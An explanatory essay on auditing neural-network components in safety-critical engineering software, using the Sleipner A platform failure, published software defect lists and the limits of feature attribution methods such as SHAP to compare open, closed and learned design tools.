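# Auditing Learned Components in Safety-Critical Engineering Software

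## Engineering software and the learned components entering it

Engineers who design bridges, aircraft, vehicles and reactors use software to predict how a design will behave before anyone builds it. They choose dimensions and materials based on predictions such as the forces in a wall or the flow of air past a turbine blade. If nobody notices a wrong prediction, the error passes into the drawings and then into what is built. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines a system as safety-critical when its failure can harm its users, the public or the environment. Firms and regulators in such fields want evidence about a design tool before anyone relies on its results, and an audit examines that evidence. For most of the history of engineering software, the evidence concerned rules written by programmers. Some programs now also contain learned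 components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data, and it is unclear how much of the established evidence applies to them.

### What a solver does

Most of these programs are built around a solver, which computes an approximate solution to stated physical equations. The equations are old and well understood. Forces balance in a solid, and a fluid conserves mass and momentum. But nobody can solve them exactly for a real shape, so the engineer divides the shape into a mesh of small pieces. In the finite element method these pieces are called "elements", and the program assumes that movement varies simply within each one, for instance linearly from corner to corner. The engineer also states the boundary conditions, meaning what holds the object in place and what pushes on it. The program then converts the differential equations into a large set of algebraic equations and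 solves those. For a structure, the solution is a list of small displacements, from which the program calculates stresses.

The accuracy of the answer depends heavily on the mesh, although the software prints results to the same number of decimal places for a coarse mesh as for a fine one. The usual elements keep neighbouring pieces joined, but the computed stresses balance the applied load only approximately. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, works through a plain wall under uniform pressure. With two elements along each edge, the stresses at one section gave a bending moment of 0.087 newton-metres, where the exact value is 0.260. The error fell below 5% only with 32 elements per edge. Even then, reading the stresses from the elements on one side of the section, instead of averaging both sides, gave an error of 20%.

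### The loss of Sleipner A

Sleipner A was a gas platform that Statoil, the Norwegian state oil company, planned for the North Sea. Its concrete base was 110 metres high and consisted of 24 hollow cells, four of which rose to form shafts. Where the straight inner walls of the cells met, they enclosed small triangular voids called "tricells". These were open at the top and filled with seawater, so their walls had to withstand the full water pressure. On 23 August 1991, a crew was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare it for its deck when one of those walls broke. Water entered a drilling shaft faster than the pumps could remove it, and the structure sank in about 18 minutes. Lindberg reports in *Sleipner A GBS* that all 22 people on board got off unhurt. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

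Statoil's own investigation traced the failure to the design, according to *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (Oil & Gas Journal, October 1991). The designers had divided the structure into 23,000 finite elements. Where the wall broke, the computed shear forces (the forces that try to slide one slice of a wall past the next) were only 53% of their correct values. *The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform* (Barry, 2013), a student paper drawn from the accident literature, describes how this happened. Some elements near the joint were badly skewed, and elements of that simple type give poor results when distorted. The analysis also returned only one stress value per element. To estimate the value at the end of the wall, where shear is greatest, the analysts fitted a parabola to the available values and extended it. Under uniform pressure, shear varies linearly along a wall,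 and the parabola gave far too low a value.

The bad mesh was one of several errors that sank the platform. To estimate how much shear the wall could bear, the designers used the formula in the Norwegian concrete code of 1977. Collins and colleagues report that this formula predicted failure under a head of 120 metres of water. The wall broke at about 65 metres. Statoil's team added that the steel in the joint was badly detailed, and that even correct forces would not have led to a correct design, because nobody had done the separate analysis the joint needed.

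The software also selected which locations the engineers would examine by hand. It checked several thousand locations against several hundred load combinations and flagged the critical ones. Because the calculated load on the tricell walls was too low and their calculated strength too high, it never flagged the ends of those walls. The designers stopped the stirrups, the steel links that resist shear, just below where the wall later failed.

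Later checks exposed the errors. The structural firm behind the design hired Collins and Vecchio, who analysed the wall with different software and a more realistic model of cracked concrete. Their first run predicted failure at 62 metres. The builder, Norwegian Contractors, commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections, which confirmed the cause, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

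The designers could have done a much simpler check. By symmetry, each end of a uniformly loaded wall carries half the load. The figures in NAFEMS's exercise correspond to a strip of wall 5 metres long under a pressure of one newton per square metre, so the load is 5 newtons and the shear at each end is 2.5 newtons. This calculation needs no mesh. A computer result at 53% of that shear would have been about 1.3 newtons. NAFEMS concludes that the Sleipner engineers apparently never did this calculation. For the replacement, designers went back to the hand methods of twenty years earlier, and most of the new base was built before corrected computer results arrived.

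### Verification, validation and audit

Engineers distinguish two kinds of evidence about a calculation. Verification shows that a program does what its specification says, for instance that it solves the stated equations correctly. Validation shows that its results agree with reality closely enough for the intended use. In *What is the need for verification, validation and quality assurance*, Rogers (2016) associates verification with the mathematics and numerics, and validation with the idealisation of the physics.

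Suppose a program's whole specification is to evaluate the Norwegian shear formula. A checker works the formula by hand for a hundred different walls, and the program matches every time, so it passes verification. For the tricell wall, the program returns 120 metres, above the 105 metres the design needed (a head of 70 metres times a safety factor of 1.5), but the real wall breaks at 65. The program fails validation for that wall, and more checking of its arithmetic would never have revealed this.

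The error in the shear forces came from the mesh at the tricell. The equations for an elastic solid were adequate, and the analysts ran them in NASTRAN, a widely used finite element program. Even if NASTRAN had passed every standard benchmark, the test problems with known answers that vendors supply, this mesh would still have given 53% of the correct shear force. Verification therefore has to cover the particular calculation as well as the program that ran it.

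In an audit, someone who did not produce such evidence reviews it to make a decision or advise on one. The auditor may be a checking engineer at another firm, a customer or a regulator. The evidence may include the record of how the tool was developed, its benchmark results, comparisons with physical tests, and the calculations for the current project. The decision is whether a program may be used for a particular purpose or whether a design may be built. In many industries the developer gathers the material into what the National Academies describe as a "safety case", which sets out the evidence and methods behind the claim that the safeguards work in the expected conditions. Neither the audit nor the safety case shifts responsibility for the design. If a structure fails, as Rogers notes, the chartered engineer who led the design is accountable.

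Collins and colleagues remark that expensive and very formal quality assurance procedures failed to detect the design errors in Sleipner, and Statoil found that few people had evaluated the results independently. Evidence that a team followed its procedure is therefore weak evidence that its results are right. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Technology and digital* gives one reason why the problem grew with computing. Calculation by hand was slow enough to give designers time to reconsider the model they were using. Computers took that time away, so engineers needed more formal ways to assess their models. Learned components make calculation faster still.

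### Neural networks

The learned components are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The results become the inputs of the next layer. In symbols, one layer computes *h* = *a*(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the input, *W* the weights, *b* the constants and *a* the curve. Developers train the network on examples with known answers. The training program compares the network's output with the known answer, shifts the weights slightly to shrink the difference, and repeats this many times. Developers do not choose the weights individually. They keep some examples out of training as test data and use the error on those to estimate how the network will do on new cases. The estimate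 is reliable only to the extent that the new cases resemble the test cases. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, observe that most current systems do poorly outside the narrow problem their developers optimised them for.

### Where learned components enter

A surrogate is a fast function that replaces a solver by imitating its results. Giacomini and Díez (2026), in *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems*, write this as *x*(*μ*) ≈ *S*(*μ*), where *μ* stands for the inputs a designer can vary, such as a wall's thickness, *x* is the result of the full model, and *S* is the surrogate. The engineer runs the solver for a selection of inputs and fits *S* to the results. This is useful when a task needs very many runs, as optimisation does. Engineers fitted polynomials in this way long before they used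 neural networks. The method does not require access to the solver's equations, so it can be used with commercial simulators, which engineers often treat as black boxes whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not.

The number of possible runs grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten values for each of six inputs make a million combinations, so the solver never runs on most of the designs someone may later ask about, and the surrogate has to estimate their results.

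Surrogates are now ordinary commercial products. In March, Ansys (2026), a large vendor of simulation software, released SimAI Pro, a desktop program that trains on a workstation. According to its documentation, it learns from a firm's earlier three-dimensional simulations and predicts the physical fields for a new design in minutes. The company advertises its AI tools as up to 100 times faster. A surrogate is trained to reproduce the solver's results, whether or not they match reality. One trained on analyses that used the Sleipner mesh would predict about half the true shear and still score excellently on its test data, which would contain the same error.

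Other tools keep the solver but use a network for one part of it. The balance of forces does not determine how a material responds to stretching, so every structural solver also needs a material law, traditionally a formula with a few measured constants. *Implementation of Hyperelastic Physics-Augmented Neural Networks in the Explicit Finite Element Codes* (2026) replaces this formula with a network for rubber-like materials in the programs Simcenter Radioss and OpenRadioss, and applies it to impacts. The network computes the energy that the material stores for a given deformation, and the derivative of that energy gives the stress. Training software computes such derivatives automatically, but the solver's Fortran routine cannot, so the routine has to contain explicit formulas for them. A script writes the whole routine, including the trained weights, because copying the numbers by hand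 would risk errors.

Learned components can also enter flow solvers through turbulence modeling. Many solvers compute only the average flow, using the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) equations, and need an extra model for the effect of the eddies that averaging removes. In *Assisted Turbulence Modeling via Data Assimilation and Machine Learning for Turbomachinery Flows* (2026), a neural network running in Python passes corrections to the solver OpenFOAM, which adds them to its momentum equation as forces. One version came within 3.08% on the plane that supplied its training data, but this result is weak evidence of its accuracy elsewhere. Buchanan and Eidi (2026), in *Bayesian neural network correction of RANS turbulence models with uncertainty quantification*, trained a correction on a single flow over a row of hills and applied it without retraining to five other flows. The correction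 improved predictions for the training flow, but the strong gain in the momentum field did not carry over consistently to the others.

Where the network sits also affects which checks will catch its errors. The half-the-load check for a wall would expose a surrogate that got the shear wrong, but not a bad material law inside a solver, because the solver still balances the forces and statics determines that shear whatever the wall is made of. The error would appear in the bending moment at the same spot, which does depend on how stiff the parts are.

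A language model, a network trained on text, is used at an earlier stage, when someone writes the code, the input file or the calculation. The finished analysis may then contain a mistake in ordinary text but no learned component. Slides from DRD (2025), a reseller of Ansys software, show a side panel in the 2025 R2 release of the flow solver Fluent, with the assistant AnsysGPT next to training material and a user forum. AnsysGPT advises the person who sets up the analysis. Cunha and colleagues describe a more ambitious and still emerging kind of system, in which a language model calls simulation tools itself, evaluates the intermediate results and selects the next run.

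### Design tools and AI that operates a machine

Most discussion of AI in safety-critical engineering concerns software that controls machines rather than design tools. The National Academies' examples of safety-critical systems include flight controls, anti-lock brakes and the emergency shutdown systems of reactors. In these systems, the machine acts on the software's output, usually before any person could read it. With a design tool, people have time to check the output before it is used. An engineer can redo the calculation, order a test or ask another firm to look, and the Sleipner base took about three years to design and build, which left time for such checks. But a design error stays in the finished object, and a concrete wall can't be corrected with a software update as a fleet of cars can.

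Standards bodies wrote IEC 61508 (programmable safety systems), ISO 26262 (road vehicles) and DO-178C (aircraft) mainly for software that runs inside the machine. Anyone who audits a design tool therefore has to work out which of the requirements still make sense for software that runs outside it.

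## What separates an open, inspectable or validated tool from a black box

An engineer who calls a program a black box may have any of several complaints. Gary Simmons, then president of the British Constructional Steelwork Association, made most of them in a 2024 *President's column* in New Steel Construction. He began with Horizon, the Fujitsu software behind the British Post Office scandal. Nobody adequately monitored Horizon's faults, which led the Post Office to wrongly accuse many of its staff of theft. Simmons was uneasy that steelwork designers had also come to rely on software, even for simple connections.

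He also worried about the formulas inside the software. Many formulas in the next generation of Eurocodes, the European design standards, come from academic studies, and he would have preferred formulas based on full-scale tests and long experience. He expected these formulas to lead to more software and AI. He conceded that there was no evidence the new methods would be unsafe, but thought engineers would find them extremely difficult to verify by traditional means. He proposed "Computer-Free-Fridays" to give future engineers hands-on experience of design.

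Simmons complained that users do not understand their tools, that nobody can see how the tools work, and that too few physical tests support the methods. These problems need different remedies. A weekly day of hand calculation would help engineers recognise an implausible result, but it would not show how a program works or provide the missing physical tests.

### Four properties

Access means that a reviewer can obtain a tool's source code and manuals and, for a learned component, also its weights and training data. Access is often partial. For example, a closed package may come with a long theory manual but no source code.

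A tool is inspectable if a competent reviewer can examine its workings and relate them to its intended function. One test is whether the reviewer would notice an error by reading them. The structural program SAP2000 contained such an error until January 2026, according to Computers and Structures' *SAP2000 v27.0.0 Release Notes* (2026). Under the German version of the European concrete code, the minimum amount of shear reinforcement depends on 0.16 *f*ctm / *f*yk, where *f*ctm is the tensile strength of the concrete and *f*yk the strength of the steel. The program used 0.16 √*f*ctm / *f*yk. For an ordinary concrete with a tensile strength of 2.9 newtons per square millimetre, this gives only 59% of the required minimum. A reviewer with the standard open would see the square root immediately. The developer corrected the documentation along with the program, so a careful reader of the manual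 may have been able to find the error without the source code.

Validating a tool requires comparing its results with reality, even when its method is open to inspection. The designers of Sleipner A used a public shear formula short enough to work by hand, yet it gave nearly twice the wall's real strength.

Understanding is a property of the user. Users understand a tool if they know what it assumes, can roughly predict its results, and can tell when a problem falls outside its assumptions. CROSS, a confidential scheme through which engineers report safety concerns, published a case in which a designer without this understanding modelled a loadbearing blockwork wall on a concrete slab as a concrete shell. A concrete wall can span across a gap like a deep beam and so relieve the slab beneath it, but blockwork can't be counted on to do this. The analysis was highly unconservative, and a contractor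 built the under-designed slab in a large house. The mistake was in the designer's model, so better code would not have prevented it. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *What we're learning from CROSS* describes the case as one of several recent reports of this kind. Another engineer, in Building Engineer's *Further example of incorrect finite element modelling*, suggests that designers who cannot predict how a modelled wall will behave should enter masonry walls only as loads, which is less convenient but usually errs on the safe side.

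A tool is a black box only to a user who cannot follow its workings, so the label depends partly on the user. A finite element program is a black box to a graduate who has never studied the method, but its developers can explain any step. The developers of a large neural network know how they trained it but cannot explain its individual results in that way.

### Five tools compared

The four properties vary separately, as five common kinds of tool show.

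| Tool | Access | Inspectability | Validation | User's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed finite element package with a long test record | Manuals, test results and defect lists, but no source code | Only the vendor can read the code; outsiders can examine the documented theory and their own model | Good for structures like those in the record | Varies widely, since the program runs whether or not the user knows the method |
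| Open-source code that nobody has validated | Complete | Possible for a reviewer who knows both the physics and the programming | None | Often limited to the authors |
| Office spreadsheet | Complete, unless someone has hidden or locked cells | Good if formulas are short and cite their sources | Often none for a sheet written for one project | High for the author, usually lower for later users |
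| Empirical formula fitted to experiments | The formula, and sometimes the test data | The arithmetic is plain, but the fitted constants have no derivation | Good within the range of the experiments | Easy to apply, including outside that range |
| Neural network with published weights | The weights, and sometimes the training data | Very little | Only what separate tests have shown | The user may know its purpose and range but cannot follow a result |

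The test record of a finite element package counts as validation only if it includes comparisons with physical experiments as well as benchmarks.

A spreadsheet can become a black box without any change to its contents. According to IStructE's *Calculation models: spreadsheets*, 95% of structural engineering professionals use spreadsheets regularly. The Institution distinguishes commercial spreadsheets, in-house ones and those an individual writes for a single project. It considers project spreadsheets the riskiest when colleagues reuse or share them, because they typically lack documentation and validation. In-house spreadsheets are often well structured, but the risk grows if the original authors leave. The formulas are still visible, but the remaining staff may not know why the author left out a particular check.

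A network with published weights differs from the spreadsheet, although anyone can read the numbers in both. Take the shear at the end of a uniformly loaded strip of wall, which is half the load. A spreadsheet can calculate this in one cell as *wL*/2, where *w* is the load per metre and *L* is the length. Suppose a firm trains a small network to give the same answer from *w* and *L*, with one layer of 20 units between input and output. It has 81 adjustable numbers: 40 weights on the inputs, 20 constants, 20 weights leading to the output and one last constant. Anyone can use these numbers to reproduce every result exactly, even by hand, but none of them represents the rule that each end carries half the load.

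If someone changes the 2 in the spreadsheet to a 3, a reviewer will see the mistake on reading the cell. The reviewer could not spot a network weight changed from 0.31 to 0.28 in the same way, because no standard or derivation fixes what the weight should be. Researchers have methods for examining what weights do, but these don't yet let a reviewer read a weight as they would read the cell. Publishing the weights therefore doesn't make the network inspectable, but it does let a reviewer run the network on inputs that its developers never reported and confirm that a design office is using the version that passed the tests.

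An engineer is justified in relying on a tool when the evidence gives good reason to expect results accurate enough for the decision at hand. Openness is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The closed package can meet the standard if its record covers similar structures and the engineer has checked the mesh and the total forces for the present one. The unvalidated code does not meet it, because its entire source is available but there is no evidence that its results match reality. A supporter of open code could object that the vendor usually compiles the closed package's record and may choose what to include. How much weight the record deserves depends partly on how many errors remain in packages that engineers have used for years.

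### Bugs in established packages

Vendors publish some of their defects. Bentley's *List of critical and high severity defects identified in STAAD.Pro V2023 build* has 21 entries for a widely used structural analysis program, four of them critical. Nineteen of the 21 dated from earlier versions, including five from the same early build. Seven of the 21 had no correction when Bentley compiled the list, including a critical defect in a slenderness calculation for the Australian steel code. Another critical defect caused the program to ignore some of the user's commands about the behavior and position of members.

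Defects can also hide a failure that the program has calculated. A slender column buckles when the load along it exceeds a limit called the Euler load. Computers and Structures' *ETABS v23.2.0 Release Notes* (2026) report that several versions of this building-design program did not show columns beyond the limit as failing in the on-screen ratios, output tables or reports when the engineer used a Chinese or Canadian steel code. A separate interactive form did warn of the failure, but without giving the reason. The SAP2000 release also corrected an error with stirrups, the links that stopped too low in the Sleipner wall. The program had not enforced the required minimum of steel when the shear exceeded what the concrete could carry alone. Other defects were harmless or made designs more conservative, so the number of defects listed is a poor measure of danger.

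Some errors are in settings or data that users rarely question. Ansys reported in 1998 that the default time-stepping scheme for one type of electromagnetic analysis gave oscillating and unreliable results. The error had been present since revision 5.2, and the company corrected it in release 5.5.1. CROSS (2026) describes an engineer who found that a program's database had the wrong properties for a steel section. Corrections help only users who install them, and CROSS (2025) includes a report on offices that may be getting unsafe results from outdated software.

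None of these lists gives a failure rate, because the vendors do not report how many calculations each defect affected. In an experiment in the early 1990s, the computer scientist Les Hatton measured something closer to a rate. He examined about 3.3 million lines of Fortran and 1.9 million lines of C without running them (Hatton, 1997, *The T-Experiments*). The programs were all in regular use and came from some 40 fields, including nuclear engineering and aerospace. He counted as faults any misuses of the programming language that would very likely cause a failure in some situation. He found about 12 serious faults per thousand executable lines of Fortran. For C, the figures in one part of the paper imply a rate of about five, and those in another part imply about eight. The rate was not related to the field or to how critical the software was.

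In a second experiment, Hatton ran nine commercial packages for processing seismic data. Competing companies had written them independently, using the same published algorithms for the main steps, and he gave them the same data and settings. Their results agreed to about six significant figures at the start of processing and to only one by the end. Several times he reported a discrepancy to the developers, and each time they found a fault and fixing it removed the discrepancy. The programs in both experiments are more than thirty years old, and compilers now catch some of the mistakes he counted, so the results are better evidence that quality systems can miss many faults than of how many remain in current packages.

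Long use tends to remove some bugs from software and leave others. *Buggy code is biased code* (Cook, 2010) explains that people notice and fix bugs that give unwanted results, while bugs that give the expected result are more likely to stay. Cook adds that errors are especially hard to notice in simulation, because people simulate when they don't know the answer. This somewhat weakens the case for a closed package, since years of satisfied users are poor evidence that it is free of errors that look plausible. Comparisons with physical tests are much better evidence, because the measured value does not depend on what the user expects. Cook's point probably applies more strongly to surrogates, because many of their errors will look like reasonable solver results.

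The idea of a bug is hard to apply to a learned component. ANSYS's *Software Errors* describes an error as a difference between the equations users have been told about and those the code solves. In SAP2000, that difference can be traced to the square root. A surrogate's developers don't state an equation for its weights to compute, so the network can give a wrong result even when the computer runs it exactly as intended. Reviewers can still look for bugs in the surrounding code, but they have to judge the network itself by its accuracy.

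### The case for open-source codes

The case for open-source engineering codes rests largely on users being able to check the code against the documented equations and correct mistakes without waiting for a vendor. *When a computer algebra program gives wrong answers* (Chen, 2014) describes a group of mathematics researchers who were using Mathematica, a closed program, to look for counterexamples to their own conjectures. One of them also used Maple and got different results. By generating random test cases, they traced the error to Mathematica's determinant function, which could return different values for the same matrix. Version 7 did not have the bug, but versions 9 and 10 did. The researchers reported it but received no useful reply, and the next release still had it.

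With the source code, they could have looked for the cause of the error and perhaps fixed it. But they found the error without the source, by comparing Mathematica with Maple, which is also a closed commercial product. The example is therefore stronger evidence that openness helps people fix errors than that it helps people find them.

Open codes contain many bugs too. In *What Causes Bugs in Numerical Simulation Software?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024) analysed 352 bugs in three open projects: the fire simulator FDS, the flow solver SU2 and the multiphysics framework Kratos. Understanding many of the causes, such as an incorrect model or incorrect starting values, required knowledge of physics or chemistry that a typical software developer may not have. Public source code is therefore of limited help unless people with that knowledge read it. Some open engineering code also comes from universities,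 and Smith (2017) complains in *Why Do Engineers Write Bad Software?* that academics seem to forget the specifications and quality tests they learned as engineers.

A vendor of closed software can do this work if customers or regulators demand it. Bentley put one release of STAAD.Pro through the quality assurance required for nuclear projects, including the US rules on reporting defects. The company said this led to many corrections, according to Digital Engineering's *Bentley Releases STAAD.Pro V8i SELECTseries 4 QA&R*. The counts do not show whether open or closed codes have fewer errors, because the programs differ in size and outsiders can see an open project's bugs more easily.

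### Should engineers avoid black boxes in safety-critical design?

Simmons did not call for a ban on black boxes. An argument for one would need these premises:

1. Engineers may rely on a result in safety-critical design only if they have good reason to think it accurate enough.
2. They have good reason only if they know how the tool produced the result.
3. The user of a black box does not know this.
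4. Using a tool in design means relying on its results.

If all four are true, engineers should not use black boxes in safety-critical design. Each is open to objection.

The requirement of good reason is hard to reject outright, but it doesn't account for what would replace the tool. An engineer who refuses a program still has to size the wall, and hand methods and readable formulas can also be wrong, as the Norwegian shear formula was. If the evidence for the alternative is worse, refusing the black box makes the design less safe. This objection matters most for new kinds of structure, where engineers do not yet have the long experience that Simmons values.

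Engineers can have good reason to rely on a tool without knowing its workings. They use fitted formulas whose constants nobody can derive, because experiments support them. The World Economic Forum's *Why do computer programs have bugs?* (2014) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing shows "the presence, not the absence of bugs". Supporters of a ban can cite this as a fair warning about any finite set of tests, but it applies to readable programs too. A better argument for them is that a fitted formula is usually short, so a reader can see how its result changes between one experiment and the next and judge whether the gap matters. Nobody can judge this by reading a network with many inputs. Without knowledge of the workings, engineers therefore need tests that cover the intended use more closely.

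Users of a black box, by definition, don't know how it works, but somebody else may. Few engineers could explain every routine in a finite element package, and they depend on developers and specialist reviewers who can. This ordinary division of labour is a good defence of closed-source code written by people, provided the reviewers have done their work. It is a weak defence of a large neural network, because the developers can't explain how it works either.

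Finally, engineers can use a tool without relying on it for the final answer. A surrogate might compare a thousand turbine blades in an afternoon, and the engineer then runs a solver on the best one. The solver may reveal if the surrogate was wrong about that blade, and if the surrogate wrongly rejected a better one, the firm loses some efficiency. But this can be dangerous when the tool's output determines what people check. The designers of Sleipner A relied on their software for every location it did not flag.

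These objections are enough to reject a general ban, but there is still a good case for requiring more tests, and more checks of individual results, for tools that nobody can inspect than for inspectable ones.

### The Institution of Structural Engineers' guidance

Engineers have worried about their software for decades. The abstract of *Bringing Technical Software out of the Twilight Zone* (1990) stated that engineers increasingly depended on technical software and had done little to influence its quality. ENR's *Book stresses stopping to think* (2002) reported on an earlier IStructE guide to calculation by computer. The current guide, *Calculation models* (Lockhart, 2026), brings hand calculations, finite element analysis and automated design under one framework. It advises engineers on forming a conceptual model of the structure before they open the software, on verifying models independently,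 and on the hidden dangers of default settings.

The guide comes with a form, IStructE's *Calculation model design and check certificate*, under which the designer checks their own calculations, a technical manager reviews them, and a checking engineer examines them separately. The form offers four levels of check, none of which depends on whether the software was open or closed. A process check confirms that the designer has done all the required analysis. Spot checks cover critical elements whose failure could endanger life. A basic check looks for ways the structure could collapse or suffer significant damage, and a full check covers every element in detail.

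For tools that engineers write themselves, the Institution does ask for readable workings. Its advice on spreadsheets is to cite the source of each equation, keep inputs separate from calculations, and avoid burying constants in formulas. Authors should never hide formulas from the user, and the Institution supplies a short macro that reveals all hidden sheets, rows and columns. Checkers should follow the important formulas by hand, then try inputs with known answers and unusual inputs the author may not have considered. If the spreadsheet fails any of these tests, someone has to correct it or state the limitation at the top.

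IStructE's *Calculation models: scripting* says that scripts "can become 'black boxes'", but treats this as avoidable. Whoever writes a script should set out the mathematics so that a checker can compare it with the design code. The script should record its inputs and outputs at each step, and stop with a clear message if someone enters a force where it needs a length. The Institution recommends building scripts from small shared modules, such as one that calculates bending in a simple beam. A checker can test such a module once, and engineers can then use it for both concrete and timber.

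A design office could follow much of this advice with a surrogate, although the Institution wrote it for ordinary scripts. The script that calls the surrogate can check units, record which version of the weights it used, and refuse inputs outside the validated range. A checker can run known and unusual cases. But the office has no equation to cite for the network's result, and the weights are the kind of unexplained constants that the Institution tells engineers to keep out of their formulas. On the certificate, the checking engineer also confirms that the methods are suitable and correctly applied. The checker can do much of that for a script by reading it, but for a surrogate has to rely on test results and separate calculations of the same design.

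## Inspecting source code and inspecting network weights

### What a reader can find that a test misses

A cantilever is a beam fixed at one end. A load at its free end moves the tip down by *PL*³/(3*EI*), where *P* is the load, *L* the length, *E* the stiffness of the material and *I* a measure of how well the cross-section's shape resists bending. Suppose a programmer types *L*² instead of *L*³. With a load of 1,000 newtons, *E* = 200 gigapascals (steel) and *I* = 10⁻⁶ m⁴, the program returns the correct 1.67 millimetres for a 1-metre beam, because 1² and 1³ are both 1. For a 2-metre beam it returns 6.67 millimetres, half the correct 13.3. A hundred tests with different loads and materials would all pass if every beam were 1 metre long.

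Someone who reads the line can compare it with a textbook and see the wrong exponent. Even without a textbook, they can see that the units of *PL*²/(*EI*) cancel, so the result is a pure number and can't be a deflection. They can also work out the error for any length. The program overestimates the deflection of beams shorter than a metre and underestimates that of longer ones, which is the dangerous direction.

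Reading the code is slow in a program with a million lines, and the formula does not show whether the real beam is firmly fixed to its support. But reading the code also improves testing, since a reviewer who sees a power of *L* knows to test several lengths.

### The same error in a trained network

Suppose a firm trains a small network on beams between 0.9 and 1.1 metres long. The network does well on test data from that range but returns 6.67 millimetres for the 2-metre beam. Running it at 2 metres exposes the error, just as it would in the program. But a reviewer who then opens the file of weights to look for the cause will not find an exponent, because the dependence on length comes from the sum of many small curves, one from each unit.

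Comparing the file with one from a correct network would not help either. If someone reorders the 20 units in a one-layer network and moves their weights with them, the outputs stay the same. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such orders, so two networks that always give the same outputs can have files that look unrelated. The developers also cannot correct the error by editing one number. They have to add longer beams to the data and retrain the network, which generally changes all the weights, so they also have to repeat the earlier tests.

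Researchers have developed several substitutes for reading the weights, of which feature attribution is probably the most familiar.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs. One method, integrated gradients, moves in small steps from a baseline (a reference set of inputs) to the actual inputs and adds up how much each input changes the output along the way.

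The choice of baseline matters even for a formula that everyone understands. The correct cantilever formula takes load and length as inputs and gives a deflection of 13.3 millimetres for the 2-metre beam. With a baseline of zero load and zero length, the method attributes 3.3 millimetres to the load and 10 to the length. If the baseline is a 1-metre beam under the same load, it attributes 11.7 millimetres to the length and nothing to the load. If the baseline is an unloaded 2-metre beam, it attributes all 13.3 millimetres to the load. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats this dependence as a failure only if researchers omit their baseline or present the result as the one true attribution.

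Attribution can sometimes reveal an error that an ordinary test misses. For the 1-metre beam, the correct and mistyped formulas both give a deflection of 1.67 millimetres, but attribution with the zero baseline assigns 75% of it to the length under the correct formula and 67% under the mistyped one. The shares differ because the method also evaluates the formula at shorter lengths. However, the auditor has to know that 75% is right, and an auditor who knows that could have tested a second length instead.

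SHAP, another widely used method, is based on game theory. It supplies the inputs to the model one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction. The exact calculation covers every subset of the inputs, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes it as intractable in general. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

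At each step, SHAP must fill in the inputs it has not yet supplied. The "interventional" version draws them from the data without regard to the inputs already supplied, while the "conditional" version draws only values that fit with those inputs. The two give the same answer when the inputs are independent, but engineering inputs are often correlated, as when longer beams are also deeper.

Suppose that in a firm's past designs the depth of a beam and its weight per metre always rose together. A surrogate trained on these designs uses the depth and ignores the weight. For one beam, it predicts a deflection 4 millimetres below average. Interventional SHAP attributes all 4 millimetres to depth. Conditional SHAP attributes 2 to depth and 2 to weight, because anyone who knows the weight can infer the depth. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two versions can differ by an arbitrary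 factor when inputs are perfectly correlated. The interventional version runs the surrogate on beams that nobody would build, such as deep but very light ones, while the conditional version attributes part of the prediction to an input the surrogate ignores. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) uses a simple linear model to show that each SHAP value depends only on its own input when inputs are independent, but also on the other inputs when they are correlated.

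Retraining adds another difficulty, because a second surrogate might use the weight and ignore the depth yet be equally accurate on the firm's beams. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can match the model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once. If two equally good models depend on two inputs in opposite orders, a ranking that matches each model has to change between them. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, but they used boosted decision trees, so this figure does not give a rate for neural networks. Averaging the results of at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, but left equally important inputs tied. The average is also of limited use in an audit, because it may not describe the one network the firm installs.

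*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) reports the more encouraging result that surrogates with similar errors also had highly correlated SHAP values. This suggests that the attributions were not specific to one model. It is weaker evidence that they were correct, since surrogates trained on the same simulations can make the same mistake.

Developers can often avoid the correlation problem by choosing simulation runs in which depth and weight vary separately. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, describe such control over the data as typical of simulation work. A firm that trains a surrogate on its archive of finished designs lacks that control. An auditor can give attributions more weight when the developers planned the runs. Even then, attributions can show that something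 looks wrong, for instance that the length of a beam hardly affects its predicted deflection, but not that the predictions are accurate.

### Networks that learn material laws

Pati and Mallikarjunaiah (2025), in *Neural Networks as Physics-Consistent Surrogates*, make a much stronger claim for explanation methods. They trained networks to reproduce three textbook laws, which describe rubber-like solids, metals that deform permanently, and materials that relax slowly under load. They used the laws to calculate the training data, with 10,000 loading sequences for each material. They applied integrated gradients, SHAP and related methods, and concluded that the networks had learned the underlying mechanisms and were not merely fitting curves.

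For the rubber, the attributions had a correlation of 0.97 with the material's stiffness, which here means the slope of its stress-stretch curve. The corresponding correlation for the metal was 0.93. The rubber result adds little information beyond the ordinary test error. Stretch was the network's only input, and one of the methods multiplies the stretch by the slope of the network's output. A smooth network that closely matches a smooth curve will usually come close to its slope too, so a network that had only fitted the curve would probably have passed.

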